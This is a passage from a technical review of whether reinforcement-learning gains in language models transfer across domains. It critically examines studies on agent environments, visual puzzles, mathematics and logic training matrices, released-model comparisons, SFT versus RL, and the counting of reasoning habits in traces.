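Every run succeeded in the environment it was trained on, but performance fell in all twelve tests in other environments. When Liu and colleagues say that one environment generalises better than another, they mean that training on it reduces performance in other environments less.

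ALFWorld training lowered SciWorld success more than Sokoban or WebShop training did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects. Surface similarity therefore did not predict how much success would drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the drop depends instead on how much text the agent reads at each step and how many actions a task requires. Sokoban and SciWorld involve a lot of text and long sequences of actions, while ALFWorld's descriptions are only about half as long and WebShop tasks take fewer steps.

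The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to separate these explanations from others. They also counted every failed attempt as 50 steps long, so their measure of planning partly reflects how often attempts failed.

They tested the first explanation directly by adding irrelevant text, such as advertisements in the shop, to half of the training attempts. After WebShop training, this raised ALFWorld success from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% before RL. This was the only clear case of positive transfer from this starting model. The extra text helped less after training on ALFWorld or Sokoban, where every result outside the trained environment stayed below its starting level.

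The losses could also be a side effect of learning more in the trained environment, since training on ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. Liu and colleagues checked this by training on Sokoban for 300 steps, which raised the gain on Sokoban to 68.4 points. WebShop success was then 36.9%, still higher than the 30.5% after ALFWorld training. But SciWorld success was 9.7%, about the same as the 10.0% after ALFWorld training, so greater specialisation may explain some of the difference.

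The starting model made a large difference too. Sokoban training lowered WebShop success by 4.3 points in the main experiment, but by 19.4 points (from 34.4% to 15.0%) when the starting model had received a little RL on WebShop and no SFT. SFT seems to have protected the environments in its data, but it had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which was not in the data. WebShop training lowered Sokoban success by 5.1 points when the model had earlier received SFT, and left it almost unchanged when the model had not. Qwen and Gemma also had opposite results after identical mathematics training, which is another example of one row of a matrix changing with the base model.

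### Training without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with written reasoning switched off, so that the agent gave only its next action. After training on ALFWorld, the agent that reasoned succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% for the agent that didn't. Their gains in ALFWorld were much closer, at 60.6 points with reasoning and 51.3 without.

The other results mostly point the same way:

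| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.0% | 25.8% |
| SciWorld | ALFWorld | 19.8% | 6.2% |
| SciWorld | WebShop | 35.8% | 32.5% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| SciWorld | Sokoban | 12.0% | 14.0% |

Sokoban was the exception. Agents trained on WebShop or SciWorld did slightly better on it without reasoning than with it, and training on Sokoban itself raised scores by 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 points with it.

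This is good evidence that written reasoning matters outside the trained environment, but it does not show that a reasoning habit transferred. The 30.5% is a drop from 38.3%. Reasoning was also switched off in both training and testing, so the agent without reasoning may have failed in WebShop because it learned something narrower or because it could not reason during the test. Testing each trained agent in both modes would separate these explanations. The researchers would also need the starting model's score without reasoning, which could already be very low.

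The size of the main contrast is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 17.8% instead of 30.5% for what should be the same result. At 17.8%, the agent with reasoning still does far better than 1.0%, but the gap is much smaller.

### Leaving out one visual puzzle

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, used a leave-one-out design on puzzles about topology, the spatial relations that survive bending and stretching. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images, with GRPO on four kinds of puzzle and tested it on a fifth. Accuracy on each kind of puzzle, in percent:

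| Puzzle | Before training | RL with this puzzle included | RL on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beads: give the order of colours along a string | 9.3 | 34.7 | 26.5 |
| Knots: say, for example, whether a loop is really knotted | 11.2 | 42.7 | 15.5 |
| Sheep: find the animals inside a fence | 9.4 | 25.3 | 8.9 |
| Assembly: find the parts that form a separable piece | 32.1 | 38.5 | 31.3 |
| Maze: find the points that can be reached | 9.2 | 10.1 | 8.2 |

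When the model had never trained on the bead puzzle, it still improved on it by about two thirds as much as when it had. The equivalent figure was about a seventh for the knot puzzle and zero for the others.

The middle column matters for interpreting the failures. Training on the sheep puzzle itself added 16 points and training on the other tasks added none, so the puzzle was learnable but the other training did not transfer to it. On the maze, even direct training added less than a point, so that result can't be used to judge transfer.

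The large gain on the bead puzzle is harder to explain. Both the bead and knot puzzles require following a curved line, so the model may have learned to trace lines. But it may also have learned to give answers in the right form, which would raise its score even if it read the images no better. To find out, one could remove only the knot puzzles from the training data and see whether the gain on beads disappears.

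Ge and colleagues conclude that gains carry over to a held-out task only in selected cases. Their model has only 2 billion parameters. All the puzzles come from one benchmark, so a "held-out" task here is another puzzle of the same general sort, much closer to the training tasks than law is to mathematics.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

A larger change of subject appears in the matrix by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the puzzle set contained 36 other kinds of task. The tests for mathematics and science were MATH500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Accuracy in percent:

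| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training step | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Logic training raised the mathematics score by 24 points, nearly as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from logic training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model saw a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so RL on almost anything can bring out its mathematical ability, whereas logic and puzzles need their own training.

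Some of these gains may have a simpler explanation. Each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, so many of its responses can't have contained a usable answer. Mathematics and logic training raised the score to about 20%, still worse than guessing. The model could have made these gains entirely by learning to finish its responses and mark its answers properly.

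Another study of the same base model supports this. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 71.6% on MATH500 and 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, before RL. After RL on mathematics with a program checking the answers, the MATH500 score rose to 79.8% and the GPQA Diamond score stayed at 43.4%. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different RL algorithms, training problems and versions of GPQA. Still, when the evaluation gave the base model a reasonable score, the gain in mathematics was much smaller than in the other study, and there was no transfer to science.

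In an earlier and broader study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found an asymmetry similar to the one in Yang and colleagues' matrix. They built GURU, a collection of about 92,000 problems in six domains. Mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables needed training of their own. Training only on hard mathematics problems could also hurt performance on easy tasks in other domains. A row labelled "mathematics" should therefore state how difficult the problems were, because easy and hard mathematics may affect other domains differently.

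### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two or three domains in succession. Training on mathematics and then science led to scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order led to 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, with the science score falling back to about the level of guessing.

With three domains, the best and worst orders were 14 points apart on average:

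| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Forgetting, where each new stage overwrites the last, may explain the low science score in the worst order, but it can't explain the logic score. The model trained on logic last and still scored only 63.8% on it, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone, so the earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn. They may have made the model's attempts more alike, which would leave GRPO with fewer differences in reward to learn from, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

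Across all twelve three-domain sequences, those with mathematics before science had a higher average than any sequence of the same three domains with mathematics after science. That consistency makes a fluke unlikely. The study's smaller effects deserve more caution. Models trained on logic alone scored 97.7% on the logic test in the first set of experiments and 88.1% in the second, and models trained on mathematics scored 66.3% and 82.8% on MATH500. These differences between similar runs are larger than many of the effects of training order.

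The description of any multi-stage training run should include the order of the domains, because a claim that science training harms mathematics may be true in one order and false in the other. Mixing the domains avoids having to choose an order and gave the best average in both sets of three, though some sequences did better in mathematics.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Each cell in a transfer matrix measures the effect of a whole training setup. Switching the training domain from mathematics to conversation usually changes the prompts, the reward and the form of the answers together, so the matrix can't show which of them produced the gain.

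Yin and colleagues varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, a mixture of subjects on the web, or ordinary chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer, or from a reward model, which was trained on human preferences and scores the whole response without access to the correct answer. All runs used PPO and the same number of training steps.

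| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

There is no run that combines chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no correct answer to check.

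Neither the choice of prompts nor the choice of reward made much difference for mathematics and programming. Chat training produced 93% of the MATH500 gain that mathematics training with a verifier did. Both choices mattered more for conversation, where mathematics training with a verifier produced only 45% of the gain from chat training, and changing the reward added 4 points with mathematics prompts but 13 with web questions. A reward model can improve conversation only to the extent that good and bad responses to the prompts can differ in more than the final answer.

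A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower conversation scores but ranked the three runs it rated in the same order. Four runs with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same asymmetry.

Two things make the transfer from chat to mathematics less surprising. The chat prompts covered several domains, not just casual conversation, and the researchers note that a reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning from its own training data.

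The mathematics gains in this study mostly reflect better reasoning. Yin and colleagues examined the errors on MATH500 and found that answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%, while answers with correct reasoning in the wrong format were rare even before training. The programming gains are harder to interpret. The larger base model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for the smaller one, and all four kinds of training raised the larger model's score to between 85% and 90%. A bigger model is unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so much of this gain may come from presenting code in a form the test can run.

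Pairing each type of prompt with each reward narrows the possible causes, but the prompt types still differ in subject matter, response length and style. To test a particular habit, researchers would have to vary that habit while keeping the problems and reward the same, for example by training on solutions with and without a final check.

### Why the split must follow task families

To test transfer, researchers have to keep whole task families out of training. A random split puts items from every family in both training and the test, so even a perfect test score is only an in-distribution result.

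The distinction is easy to lose when a model or program generates the training data. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) developed a method for tasks on which an agent nearly always fails. When every attempt in a group fails, the model gets access to the scoring criteria, finds the step where an attempt went wrong and rewrites that step. The repaired attempt then provides a successful example for RL training.

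They tested the method on Claw-Eval, a varied benchmark of agent tasks, using 20 tasks chosen because the untrained model rarely solved them. With it, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 26.25% to 85.00%, compared with 52.50% for ordinary GRPO and 61.25% for the best competing method.

This is a large improvement on difficult tasks, but it is not evidence of transfer to new ones, because Chen and colleagues synthesised training data specifically for those 20 tasks. In a transfer matrix, the 85.00% result belongs on the diagonal, where the training and test families are the same. To measure transfer, the researchers would need to test on families for which nobody had synthesised training data.

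The gain on task families left out of training would probably be smaller, and some of the difference could come from the tests. Agent environments sometimes contain tasks that no agent can complete, for example because a necessary file is missing. Suppose a set of 100 tasks from these families includes 25 impossible ones, and training raises the agent's success rate from 55% to 65%. That 10-point gain is 22% of the 45 points the agent needed for a perfect score, but half of the 20 points it could have gained.

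This argument is legitimate only with independent evidence that the tasks are impossible. Otherwise researchers could excuse any weak result by calling the failed tasks unsolvable. A person or a reference program should try each task before training begins, and the researchers should report scores with and without the tasks they exclude.

Researchers should also fix the task families, and divide them into training and held-out sets, before they synthesise any data. Two tasks with different stories but the same solution belong on the same side of the split. Researchers should use only the training families to choose settings and checkpoints. Otherwise the held-out families influence the model even though none of their items appears in its training data.

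## Comparing released models with the models they came from

Filling in a transfer matrix takes a lot of compute because every row needs its own training run. But developers have already released many reasoning models, and the models these were trained from are often public too. Researchers can instead compare the two models in each pair on subjects inside and outside the developer's declared training data.

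This design is observational, because the models' developers chose the data and the training method. It covers more training recipes than most research groups could try themselves. However, two released models usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why one transfers better than the other. Two large studies of this kind reached conclusions that seem opposed. One attributes poor transfer to RL, while the other finds that RL transfers better than SFT.

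### Eighteen models from a pool of 466

In April 2025, Hu and colleagues collected 466 text-generation models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Each had at least ten likes and a description that mentioned reasoning or chain of thought. A language model screened the descriptions, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 31 models had gone through RL. They kept 12 that had public RL data, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a base model with training beyond pretraining. They then added Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-3B, which was trained on coding problems it generated itself, and five larger versions of models already listed.

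The researchers tested the 18 models and their base models on 16 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics, seven cover programming, and five cover what the researchers call knowledge-intensive reasoning: PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact (deciding whether a table supports a statement).

The gain for a domain is a weighted average over its benchmarks:

gain = Σ N × R × (score after training − base score) / Σ N × R

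N is the number of problems in a benchmark and R is the number of attempts at each problem. R is 16 for the two smallest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and 1 for the rest. For example, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model trained on mathematics, gained 7.6 points on GSM8K (1,319 problems), 5.0 on MATH-500 (500 problems), 5.2 on AIME (30 problems, 480 attempts) and 1.4 on AMC (40 problems, 640 attempts). The average gain, weighted by total attempts (N × R), is 5.4 points.

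Hu and colleagues checked for significance with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which pools the odds of a correct answer across benchmarks. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 1.5, and a pooled ratio of 1 means no change. DeepScaleR's ratio was 1.36 in mathematics and 1.07 elsewhere, both significantly above 1.

On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points inside their training domains and lost 3.19 points outside them. Individual models varied enormously (changes in percentage points):

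| Model | Declared RL data | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| OREAL-7B | Mathematics | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, code | +7.0 | −26.4 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B | Code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B | Code | +25.0 | +24.3 |
| Fino1-8B | Finance | −3.8 | −27.9 |

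### A few models and two benchmarks dominate the averages

Outside the training domain, three models lost more than 20 points, and the rest gained 1.3 points on average. Inside it, two models gained more than 20 points, and the rest lost 0.2 points on average. The median change, which is less sensitive to these extremes, is still a gain of 1.7 points inside the domain and a loss of 2.5 outside.

Thirteen of the 18 models did better inside their domain than outside it. The average difference is 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 4 across models, so it could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). Hu and colleagues' significance test can't rule that out, because it only tests whether one trained model differs from one base model. With benchmarks this large, even a loss of 1.3 points is significant in that test. The 18 pairs share only 12 base models, so they are not fully independent.

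Eight of the models lost accuracy in the domain they had trained on. These models fail the in-distribution check, so their results elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer.

The published averages also don't weight every benchmark equally. Judging from the published scores and averages, LegalBench has about 60% of the weight among the five knowledge benchmarks, and FinBench has about a quarter. Together, the five greatly outweigh the mathematics and programming benchmarks. For a model trained on mathematics, the "out-of-domain" figure therefore mostly reflects performance on law and finance. Equal weighting would give a different result.

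### Other explanations for the losses

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the developers used different algorithms, settings and mixtures of data. A model may therefore transfer badly because its learning rate was too high, for example, rather than because it was trained on the wrong domain.

The declared training data may also be incomplete. The study labels Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction following, but it scored 56.2% on AIME, compared with 2.9% for its base model. Instruction-following training is unlikely to produce such a jump, so the model probably also received mathematics training that the label omits.

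Selecting models by popularity could widen the gap between domains. Developers tend to release models that did well on the benchmarks they were targeting, and users tend to like those models. Most developers were targeting mathematics and programming, so this selection probably inflates gains there and has less effect on scores in law and medicine.

Some of the largest score changes seem to come from changes in answer format. Skywork's score on TabFact fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. Random guessing on these true-or-false questions would score about 50%, so most of the responses can't have contained a usable answer. Format can also exaggerate a gain. The base model for Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, and the trained model solved 76.8%. The base model is itself a coding model, so its low score is probably due to presenting its code in the wrong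 format.

### Three runs from the same starting model

To remove the differences between recipes, Hu and colleagues trained three models themselves. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and went through GRPO with the same settings, on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects. The table shows some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Mathematics run | Code run | Knowledge run |
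|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The mathematics run gained 3.13 points in its own domain and lost 1.81 outside it. The code run also gained significantly in its own domain and lost significantly elsewhere. The knowledge run improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge benchmarks, even though its reward on the training problems rose by 71%.

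FinBench accounts for nearly all of the mathematics run's loss. Six of the seven programming scores rose, and LegalBench barely changed. FinBench fell by 5 to 11 points in all three runs, whatever the training data, so the cause may be something the runs had in common rather than a conflict between mathematics training and finance tasks.

These losses are also far smaller than the worst ones among the released models. RL on a single domain evidently does not normally cause losses of more than 20 points, at least with this recipe.

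The figures in the table are less certain than they look. Hu and colleagues also trained on mathematics for two epochs (passes through the data), saving checkpoints during the run. After one epoch, this run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% for the main run, which also lasted one epoch. Such a large difference suggests that the evaluation or the settings changed. Within the longer run, the drop in performance outside mathematics grew slowly, from 0.3 points after 100 steps to 1.5 after 1,200.

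### Structured and unstructured domains

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues call mathematics and programming structured, because solutions follow definite logical steps. They call law, finance and medicine unstructured, because these require interpretation, background knowledge and judgements about incomplete information. In their account, RL gains carry over between structured domains but not from structured to unstructured ones.

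There is reasonable support for transfer between mathematics and programming. Among the released models, those trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 points in programming, and those trained only on code gained 15.4 points in mathematics. The controlled runs, however, showed clear transfer only from mathematics to programming.

To measure how similar the domains are, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems. GPT-4o then labelled each step in the reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. The researchers compared each pair of domains using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when each kind of step is equally common in both domains. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge domain, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge domain.

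This measure fits the strong link between mathematics and programming, but not the rest of the results. Programming is much further from the knowledge domain than mathematics is, yet the code run lost 4.8 points on FinBench while the mathematics run lost 7.3.

Hu and colleagues also report that models trained on unstructured domains gained 21.4 points in mathematics, and suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the components of structured reasoning. The individual scores do not support this. Nemotron gained about 24 points and a chat model about 2, while the two finance models lost about 4 and 11. The average of these changes is far from 21.4, and the only large gain comes from Nemotron, whose data label is doubtful.

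### Does the fault lie in RL itself?

Hu and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the RL algorithm itself, not just to overfitting on large datasets. Their main evidence is that Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B lost 23.3 points outside programming, even though it was trained on almost no external data.

This model is a poor test of the claim. It had little external data, but it was still trained on a narrow range of problems, because it generated its own coding tasks. Its scores rose on six of the nine benchmarks outside programming, including all four in mathematics. The average change is negative because its score on LegalBench, the benchmark with the most weight, fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives it as 38.8 points. The 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.3 points outside programming, but much of that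 gain may also be due to format, because its base model scored only 4.3% on TabFact.

Hu and colleagues did not train another model on the same problems by a different method, so they have not shown that RL is responsible. They repeated the mathematics run with DAPO and got a similar result, but DAPO is closely related to GRPO.

They also repeated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. They count this as further evidence of poor transfer, because the gap between the two figures is about 5 points, as it was for the Qwen model. But the average elsewhere still rose, so RL on mathematics doesn't have to lower it. The 1.4-point gain may not reflect better reasoning, though, because it includes a rise in the MedQA score from 20.1% to 53.5%, and mathematics problems can't have taught the model that much medicine.

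The evidence supports the weaker claim in Hu and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract, that gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish in domains with different reasoning patterns.

### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT with RL directly. They tested more than 20 released models that were good at mathematics, using 12 benchmarks in three groups:

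- **mathematics:** MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench;
- **other reasoning:** LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (science), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (healthcare exams);
- **non-reasoning:** CoQA (questions about a passage), IFEval (following instructions), HaluEval (recognising made-up content) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

Their Transferability Index (TI) compares the gain in one of the last two groups with the gain in mathematics:

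relative gain = (score after training − base score) / base score

TI = 100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100 means that the group improved as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative index means that it got worse (provided mathematics improved). For one RL model that Huan and colleagues trained themselves, the non-reasoning scores were:

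| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average is 51.6%. The relative gains in mathematics were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, which average 175.9%, so the index is 100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3.

Nearly 90% of the non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA, where the base score was very low. Without CoQA the index would be 4.6. The benchmark with the lowest base score can dominate when gains are relative, just as the benchmark with the most questions can dominate under Hu and colleagues' weighting.

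The index also depends on how much the model improved in mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained two SFT models, one on solutions with long reasoning and one on solutions without it. The long-reasoning model lost more of its non-reasoning score on average (65% against 45%) but had the better index (−41 against −250), because it gained much more in mathematics. Anyone who uses the index should therefore also report the average changes in mathematics and non-reasoning scores.

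### The SFT and RL models started from different places

All nine SFT models in Huan and colleagues' main comparison had a negative non-reasoning index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, about the same as the SFT model LIMO-32B (−6.7).

But the two groups had different starting points. All six RL models came from models that had only been pretrained, while seven of the nine SFT models came from models that already followed instructions well, so their scores could fall much further. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7% after SFT, and SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4% after RL. The first counts as a large loss and the second as a small gain, even though the two models ended with nearly the same score.

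One pair avoids this problem. Huan and colleagues made an SFT counterpart to General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, an RL model, using the same pretrained model and a distilled version of the same dataset. The non-reasoning index was 38.9 for the RL version and −56.6 for the SFT version.

### Mathematics-only training with SFT and RL

Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment also gave both methods the same start. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL run used GRPO for 140 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. The SFT runs used correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, either with its long reasoning mode on ("thinking") or with it off. Some of the scores, in percent:

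| Benchmark | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

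RL raised all 12 scores, while both kinds of SFT improved science and planning but lowered all four non-reasoning scores. The difference between SFT and RL therefore remains when both start from the same model and use the same problems.

It is less clear what the SFT models lost. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, the developer's finished model, which can answer with or without thinking. Without thinking, it scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval. With thinking, it scored 42.9% and 5.5%. The model's parameters are identical in both modes, so forgotten skills can't explain these differences. The SFT model trained on thinking solutions scored about the same as Qwen3-14B with thinking, and may have lost points simply because it wrote long reasoning where the benchmark expected a direct answer.

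One of its responses shows how this can happen. The prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin its response by repeating the request. The model began by discussing the request instead, which broke the rule, and then kept returning to the same points for more than 3,000 tokens. The RL model repeated the request and wrote the email.

Unwanted thinking can't explain everything, though. The model trained on solutions without thinking did just as badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

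The RL result may also be less general than it looks. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues did a similar run on the same pretrained model, the IFEval score fell by 6.6 points instead of rising by 0.8. Their run was longer, and its data and evaluation may have differed too. Small changes on a single benchmark shouldn't count as evidence for or against transfer until someone has repeated the run.

Huan and colleagues also measured each trained model's KL divergence from the base model. On MATH500 it was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT without thinking, and on IFEval it was 0.019 and 0.283. RL therefore changed the model much less, which fits its smaller losses. The low divergence doesn't explain RL's gains, since a model with no further training would have zero divergence and no gains.

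The abstract of the later, ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* now attributes transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current responses, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. This is a better explanation than RL alone. In the first version, the RL model learned from its own attempts and the SFT models learned from another model's solutions, so both the training method and the source of the text differed. *The Generalization Spectrum* also found that SFT transferred better when the solutions came from the model itself. The length of training may matter too, as Ren and colleagues argue that some reported SFT failures come from stopping too early.

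### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that RL on mathematics improves programming, and that progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere. They disagree about the effect of RL on more distant tasks, but they made different comparisons. Hu and colleagues compared RL models with the models they were trained from and found small average losses. Huan and colleagues compared RL with SFT and found that SFT did more harm. RL could lower some distant scores and still do less harm than SFT.

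The studies also used different base models. Hu and colleagues mostly excluded purely pretrained models, while all of Huan and colleagues' RL models started from them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B appears in both studies, as the base of an RL model in Hu and colleagues' and as the result of SFT in Huan and colleagues'. A distilled model like this one already writes long reasoning, so RL has less to add. A purely pretrained model is also more likely to gain from learning the answer format, which would make RL appear to transfer more widely.

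The controlled runs remove several confounds in the comparison of released models, but they don't resolve this disagreement, because neither study applied both methods to both kinds of starting model. Doing so would take four runs on the same mathematics problems, with SFT and RL each starting from a pretrained model and from its instruction-tuned version. If RL improves scores on distant tasks only when it starts from the pretrained model, much of its apparent transfer is probably general practice in answering questions.

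## Whether the habit itself carries over, or only the score

Suppose the model that learned to check equations by substitution also gains 6 points on medical questions. It may now check whether its diagnosis accounts for every symptom, or it may only have learned to finish its responses in time and mark its answers properly, which could raise the score just as much. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure how often the habit appears in the reasoning traces on the same test questions before and after training.

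There are four possible results:

| | Score rises | Score does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Habit becomes more frequent** | The habit may have carried over and helped | The habit carried over but did not help |
| **Habit does not become more frequent** | Something else raised the score, or the model uses the habit without writing it down | No sign of transfer |

Even when both rise, the habit may not have caused the gain, because training changes many things at once.

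A habit can carry over without helping if the model rereads its diagnosis and approves it every time, or notices a mistake but lacks the knowledge to fix it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that reflection mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes it. Kang and colleagues also found that training on traces with reflection made models' first attempts more accurate. A habit in the training data can therefore raise scores even if it does little when the trained model uses it.

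If neither rises, researchers should first check that the habit became more frequent on the trained task. Otherwise there was no habit to transfer.

### Four habits in a number game

Many studies of reasoning traces use four habits defined by Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*:

- **verification:** checking a result;
- **backtracking:** giving up an approach that fails and trying another;
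- **subgoal setting:** choosing an intermediate target;
- **backward chaining:** working back from the goal to the starting point.

"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The paper used a language model to label four habits in their responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. All four were much more common in Qwen's responses, even before training.

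To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a little SFT on solutions that displayed chosen habits, then repeated the RL. Llama now did as well as Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help, and Llama stayed at about 30–35%.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the habits and kept the RL the same. But it shows that the habits help a model learn Countdown, not that they carry over from Countdown to other tasks. In an experiment that came closer to testing transfer, the researchers trained Llama on web pages about mathematics, rewritten to contain the habits, and RL on Countdown then brought Llama to Qwen's level. Pages with few signs of the habits had little effect.

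Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing down why a combination failed, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. It tried combinations one after another until one worked. Counting written checks at this stage would suggest that the model had lost the habit, although it was still rejecting wrong combinations.

### How to count a habit

The easiest way to detect the habit is to count keywords. *ReflCtrl* (2025) labels a step as reflective if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". In an audit of 1,000 traces judged by a language model, this rule overcounted when several keywords occurred in one stretch of reflection.

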